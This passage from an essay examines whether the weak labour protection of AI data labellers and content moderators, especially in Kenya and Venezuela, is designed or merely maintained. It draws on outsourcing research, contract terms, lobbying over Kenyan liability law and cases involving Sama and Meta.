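But their theory doesn't require a designer. A "dispositif" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for a network of texts, habits, institutions and objects that shapes what people do. In his account, power works through the network without anyone having to hold it. Instructions threaten workers with a ban, the software accepts only the client's labels, and workers obey because they need the money. Each part strengthens the others, even if different people made them for different reasons.

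Some of the gaps in protection were designed. The Venezuelan platforms paid out only after a worker had accumulated $5 to $12, when workers earned about $20 a week on average. Workers who lost their account before reaching the threshold lost the money. Transfer fees could justify a threshold, but they don't justify keeping a banned worker's earnings.

Muldoon and colleagues put more weight on competition between contractors, which leaves each of them little room to offer better terms. Many decision-makers at Sama enforced strict targets because they believed clients would demand them. Workers who complained of fatigue were told they would lose their jobs if the client pulled out. Weak protection can spread this way without anyone wanting it. But some of the better conditions at Sama existed because clients had asked for them, so many clients could have done more.

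Three of the same researchers, James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, extend this argument in their book *Feeding the Machine* (2024). They describe AI as an "extraction machine" that turns people's labour and creativity into profit for a few companies. They expect more from organised workers and binding rules than from companies' goodwill.

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* calls precarity "not incidental but structural", but its survey is too narrow to support this. The paper bases the claim on similar conditions across companies and countries, yet 62 of the 66 respondents who gave their location were in Kenya, and 48 of the 68 who named an employer had worked for Sama. Other industries provide better evidence of a structural cause.

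### How other industries separate control from duty

*The Fissured Workplace* (Weil, 2014) describes how large companies in many industries stopped employing the people who do much of their work. In Equitable Growth's *In conversation with David Weil*, Weil explains that investors encouraged this in the 1980s by pressing businesses to concentrate on their core competencies. A hotel chain, for example, can control quality by specifying how to clean a room and inspecting the result, while a separate firm employs the cleaners and has the employer's duties.

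Weil also explains why this lowers wages. People who work for the same company compare their pay, so a company that pays its engineers well is under pressure to pay its cleaners well too. Once a contractor employs the cleaners, their wages become part of the price that contractors compete on. The economists Arindrajit Dube and Ethan Kaplan looked at jobs that had stayed in the United States, and estimated that outsourced cleaners earned 4 to 7 per cent less than similar cleaners employed directly, and outsourced guards 8 to 24 per cent less.

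Some executives intend to avoid employing people. According to the investment banker Steven Berkenfeld, quoted in OnLabor's *Fissured Work*, chief executives ask whether they can automate a job, then whether they can outsource it, then whether an independent contractor could do it, and hire an employee only as "the last resort."

But a company that wants to avoid the cost of employment may not want moderators to go without treatment, even if it foresees that they will. After the American settlement of May 2020, Facebook almost certainly knew that moderators in Nairobi faced similar risks. This is a serious criticism even if nobody at the company wanted anyone to fall ill.

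Weil wants companies to oversee their contractors' employment standards as closely as they oversee quality, according to Times Higher Education's *The Fissured Workplace*. Data work is well suited to this, because software that times every decision could also record how long a worker has spent on violent videos.

Gray and Suri (2019), in *Ghost Work*, also see a problem that better rules could fix. They write that the human labour behind AI is "often intentionally hidden", but this claim is about hiding the work, not about wanting workers to have few rights. They call on-demand work itself "neither inherently good nor bad", and think it becomes exploitative when the law leaves it undefined and consumers can't see it. One worker in the book, Joan, labels pictures from her home in Houston and earns about $40 in a ten-hour day. That is about $4 an hour, well below the American minimum wage of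 $7.25.

### The colonial comparison

Other critics think the relationship between countries is central. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI that also reports on data workers in Kenya and Venezuela, compares AI companies to empires. Hao argues that they take resources that don't belong to them, exploit labour, dominate research and justify this as progress for humanity. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* uses AI researcher El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi's term "digital apartheid". It argues that Africans moderate content mainly for English-speaking markets while platforms spend little on protecting African users from hate speech. Sama's moderators in Nairobi are a partial exception, since they reviewed African posts.

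Colonial history partly explains where companies send data work. France sends it to Madagascar, its former colony, where many people speak French. Tubaro argues that AI companies benefit from inequalities left by earlier globalisation. But the United States never colonised Venezuela, and China never colonised Kenya, where Chinese companies recruit workers. Low wages and a shortage of other jobs explain those cases better.

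The colonial analogy has an important limit. Colonial governments often used force or taxes to make people work, and ruled without their consent, whereas Sama's workers applied for their jobs and Kenyans elect the parliament that makes their labour law. The analogy is more convincing about who gains, since most of the profits, decisions and highly paid jobs stay abroad. It can't show whether companies intend weak protection, and Joan's earnings in Houston show that poor terms can arise without a colonial history.

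The critics also disagree about how to describe the workers. Irani stresses their invisibility, as do Gray and Suri. The African mapping study, five of whose eight authors are union leaders, warns that calling the workers "invisible" or an "underclass" can undermine their demand for recognition as skilled workers. In MIT Technology Review's *The AI gig economy is coming for you*, Mary Gray says this work continues a long-standing mistreatment of working people, but that no earlier industry had so completely sold contract labour as automation.

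### Ordinary reasons for the arrangement

Lower wages are enough to explain why a company labels images in Nairobi instead of San Francisco, just as they explain why companies move call centres. But they don't explain why someone in Nairobi should work a Saturday without pay.

Language explains why some work is done where it is, such as in an office with Amharic-speaking moderators, but it doesn't explain well why work goes to Venezuela. Most of the workers Miceli and Posada interviewed there knew little English, yet two of the platforms gave instructions only in English and the third used faulty automatic translations. Workers wrote Spanish guides for one another. Clients also don't always choose the cheapest workers. Irani heard engineers joke about blocking anyone who correctly answered a question about cricket, because they wanted to exclude Indians from tasks that needed familiarity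 with American culture.

Contractors and platforms also offer scale and speed. Uneven demand is a good reason for a developer not to hire permanent staff, but it doesn't justify leaving workers unpaid in the idle weeks.

Governments in the workers' countries want the jobs. Joan Kinyua told the AI Now Institute that Kenya has many well-educated young people who speak English but can't find work, and accused its president of giving this labour away to please technology companies. The president could reply that a badly protected job is better than none. Either way, the government has its own reason to keep protection weak. This counts against the idea that the companies planned the lack of protection, but fits well with the idea that it is being maintained.

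Workers in rich countries have made similar complaints, which suggests that the industry does not need countries with weak labour law. In the 1990s, long before AI companies hired moderators in Kenya, tens of thousands of American volunteers moderated chatrooms for the internet company AOL. Volunteers later sued, and AOL settled for $15 million. This supports Weil's account, in which a company can shed an employer's duties without leaving its own country.

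### If better pay is affordable

AI developers could pay data workers more and still build AI. Even doubling take-home pay on the OpenAI contract would have cost very little compared with the company's value. This is a strong argument against the claim that AI couldn't exist without underpaid workers, which is probably false for large developers.

Low pay saves a developer only 0.04 per cent of revenue, so it could easily afford a living wage. It therefore loses its best excuse, that it had to choose between cheap labour and having no product. But the small saving also makes a deliberate plan less likely, because executives seldom scheme for so little. They may never look at what a contractor pays its workers.

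A client can have a strong reason to resist legal liability for outsourced workers even if it has little reason to resist raising their pay. If a court awarded the 185 Kenyan moderators everything they claim, about $72 million or $387,000 each, Meta would owe roughly 0.04 per cent of its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. But Meta has in the past put the number of people reviewing its content worldwide at about 15,000. If each of them could claim the same amount, the total would be $5.8 billion.

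Labour platforms depend on weak protection more than AI developers do. If 10,000 people each waited eight hours a week for tasks, paying them $5 an hour for that time would cost a platform $20.8 million a year, so it would probably register far fewer people. The platform's present form depends on unpaid waiting, but a smaller, steadier workforce could still label the developers' data.

Specialist work supports the same conclusion. Clients who pay lawyers $400 an hour for data work don't need all of it to be cheap. Yet even well-paid projects, such as Katya's at Mercor, can end within days. Some clients evidently care more about being able to stop a project at short notice than about the hourly rate.

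Automation further weakens the claim of dependence. With more simple labelling automated and more work going to specialists, developers need badly paid labellers less than they did in 2019, although today's models still benefit from those labellers' earlier work. Gray says, however, that each technical advance creates new tasks for people, which she calls "the paradox of automation's last mile". During the Covid pandemic the Council on Foreign Relations reported her view that AI fell short at content moderation without human help. The reduced need for labellers won't necessarily improve their protection, because a client that can replace a labeller with software has even less reason to offer better terms.

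### What the contracts show

Contracts can show intent because someone chose their terms. Tighanimine and colleagues found that Teleperformance could change a worker's duties at management's discretion. Sama's contracts required workers to give their full attention during business hours and "at such other times as may be necessary", without extra pay. Sama renewed one moderator's contract twice for a year, then for one week, then for three months.

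Uncertain demand could explain the one-week renewal, but not Sama's sweeping nondisclosure agreements, which Tighanimine and colleagues regard as a means of controlling workers. The agreements do have that effect, but it is less certain that Sama intended it, because company lawyers often copy broad clauses from a template.

Differences between contractors are evidence that the work doesn't depend on weak labour protection. Of the 15 people in the mapping study's survey who reported contracts of less than three months, 14 had worked at Sama. Workers at Majorel, which took over Facebook moderation from Sama, more often had contracts of six to twelve months. The numbers are small, and some people had worked for both companies. But if Majorel could do similar work with longer contracts, moderation didn't require very short ones.

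### Whether companies look for weak law

Venezuela's 2012 labour law is strict on paper and prohibits outsourcing used to evade an employer's duties, so a company looking for weak statutes would have had little reason to choose the country. But inflation there averaged about 3,000 per cent in 2020, and workers put the minimum wage at about $1 a month in early 2021. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) cites research describing a regulatory vacuum in Venezuela, in which institutions couldn't protect workers from foreign platforms' rules.

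Miceli and Posada write that it is "not a coincidence" that the platforms were established mainly in Venezuela. They are right that platforms benefited from people's desperation. But a company looking only for cheap, educated workers would also have chosen Venezuela, so the choice of country doesn't show that the platforms wanted workers without rights.

The Argentine contractor, which Miceli and Posada call Alamo, is a similar case. It recruited in the slums of Buenos Aires and paid the legal minimum wage, $1.70 an hour in 2019. A manager said the company preferred not to hire candidates who could find an opportunity elsewhere. That preference is consistent with trying to reduce poverty or with wanting workers who couldn't afford to leave. Most of the workers had come from worse jobs and were satisfied.

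Meta's contractors also employed moderators in Germany and Spain, where workers have much stronger rights. These sites show that Meta could operate under stricter rules. They don't prove that it was indifferent to labour law, because it needed people who understood the languages and cultures.

### Who asked for weaker liability

Lobbying is the strongest evidence that the lack of protection is actively maintained. The Kenyan government introduced its bill to shield outsourcing companies' clients from workers' claims two months after the Court of Appeal ruled that the moderators' cases against Meta could proceed. Aaron Cheruiyot, the Senate majority leader, wrote that "industry players" had insisted on the change as "their ask to us as a country", according to SOMO. President William Ruto said Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda. The threat was credible because Sama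 already had offices there.

It is therefore reasonable to conclude that outsourcing companies asked for a change and that politicians responded to the risk of losing jobs. There is no comparable evidence that Meta asked for one, and although it stood to benefit from the bill, it has denied advocating it. SOMO argues that a government can become so dependent on an industry that it acts "even when there is no explicit demand". This may have happened here, but the absence of a demand does not prove influence.

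Kenya's dispute with ride-hailing companies produced direct evidence of companies opposing regulation. When the transport regulator proposed capping the commission that drivers pay at 15 per cent, Uber and its rival Bolt objected in letters that parliament later published. The final cap was 18 per cent. Uber went to court to block it, drivers went on strike, and the company withdrew the case and said it would comply. A drivers' union later accused both companies of charging more than the cap. Uber can't serve passengers in Nairobi from Accra, so it had to accept the rule or give up the market. Meta could move its moderation to another country, which made even an unspoken threat to leave more powerful.

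### What happened when workers organised

Alamo's workers organised and won places on the permanent staff, with fixed salaries and benefits. A large e-commerce firm was still the company's most important client. All the clients Miceli and Posada interviewed said that contractors cost more than platforms but produced better data. At least some clients will therefore pay for a more stable workforce, contrary to the claim of dependence.

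Sama's improvements after Fairwork's first assessment are also evidence against the claim that the industry depends on weak protection. However, two of Sama's investors were willing to accept lower margins than ordinary venture capital funds, which gave it more freedom than many competitors had. Sama improved only under scrutiny, and its score later fell, as we would expect if companies work to keep protection weak. Its liquidation doesn't prove that it couldn't afford better terms for workers, because it had also lost its main client.

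The best evidence of intent is Sama's letter dismissing Daniel Motaung. Sama disputes that the letter gives the real reason for his dismissal. If it does, Sama deliberately suppressed organising to keep Facebook as a client, though not necessarily on Facebook's instructions.

### Accusations that rest on motive

Meta is often accused of moving moderation to Ghana to find workers who were less likely to sue, and of ending its labelling contract with Sama in 2026 to punish workers for speaking out. Both accusations still rest mainly on motive and timing. Meta also had other reasons to change contractors, and no published message shows why it made either decision.

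The allegation that Meta told Majorel not to hire Sama's former moderators is easier to test because it concerns a specific instruction. If the Kenyan cases reach trial, the court could order Meta and Majorel to disclose what they wrote to each other about recruitment.
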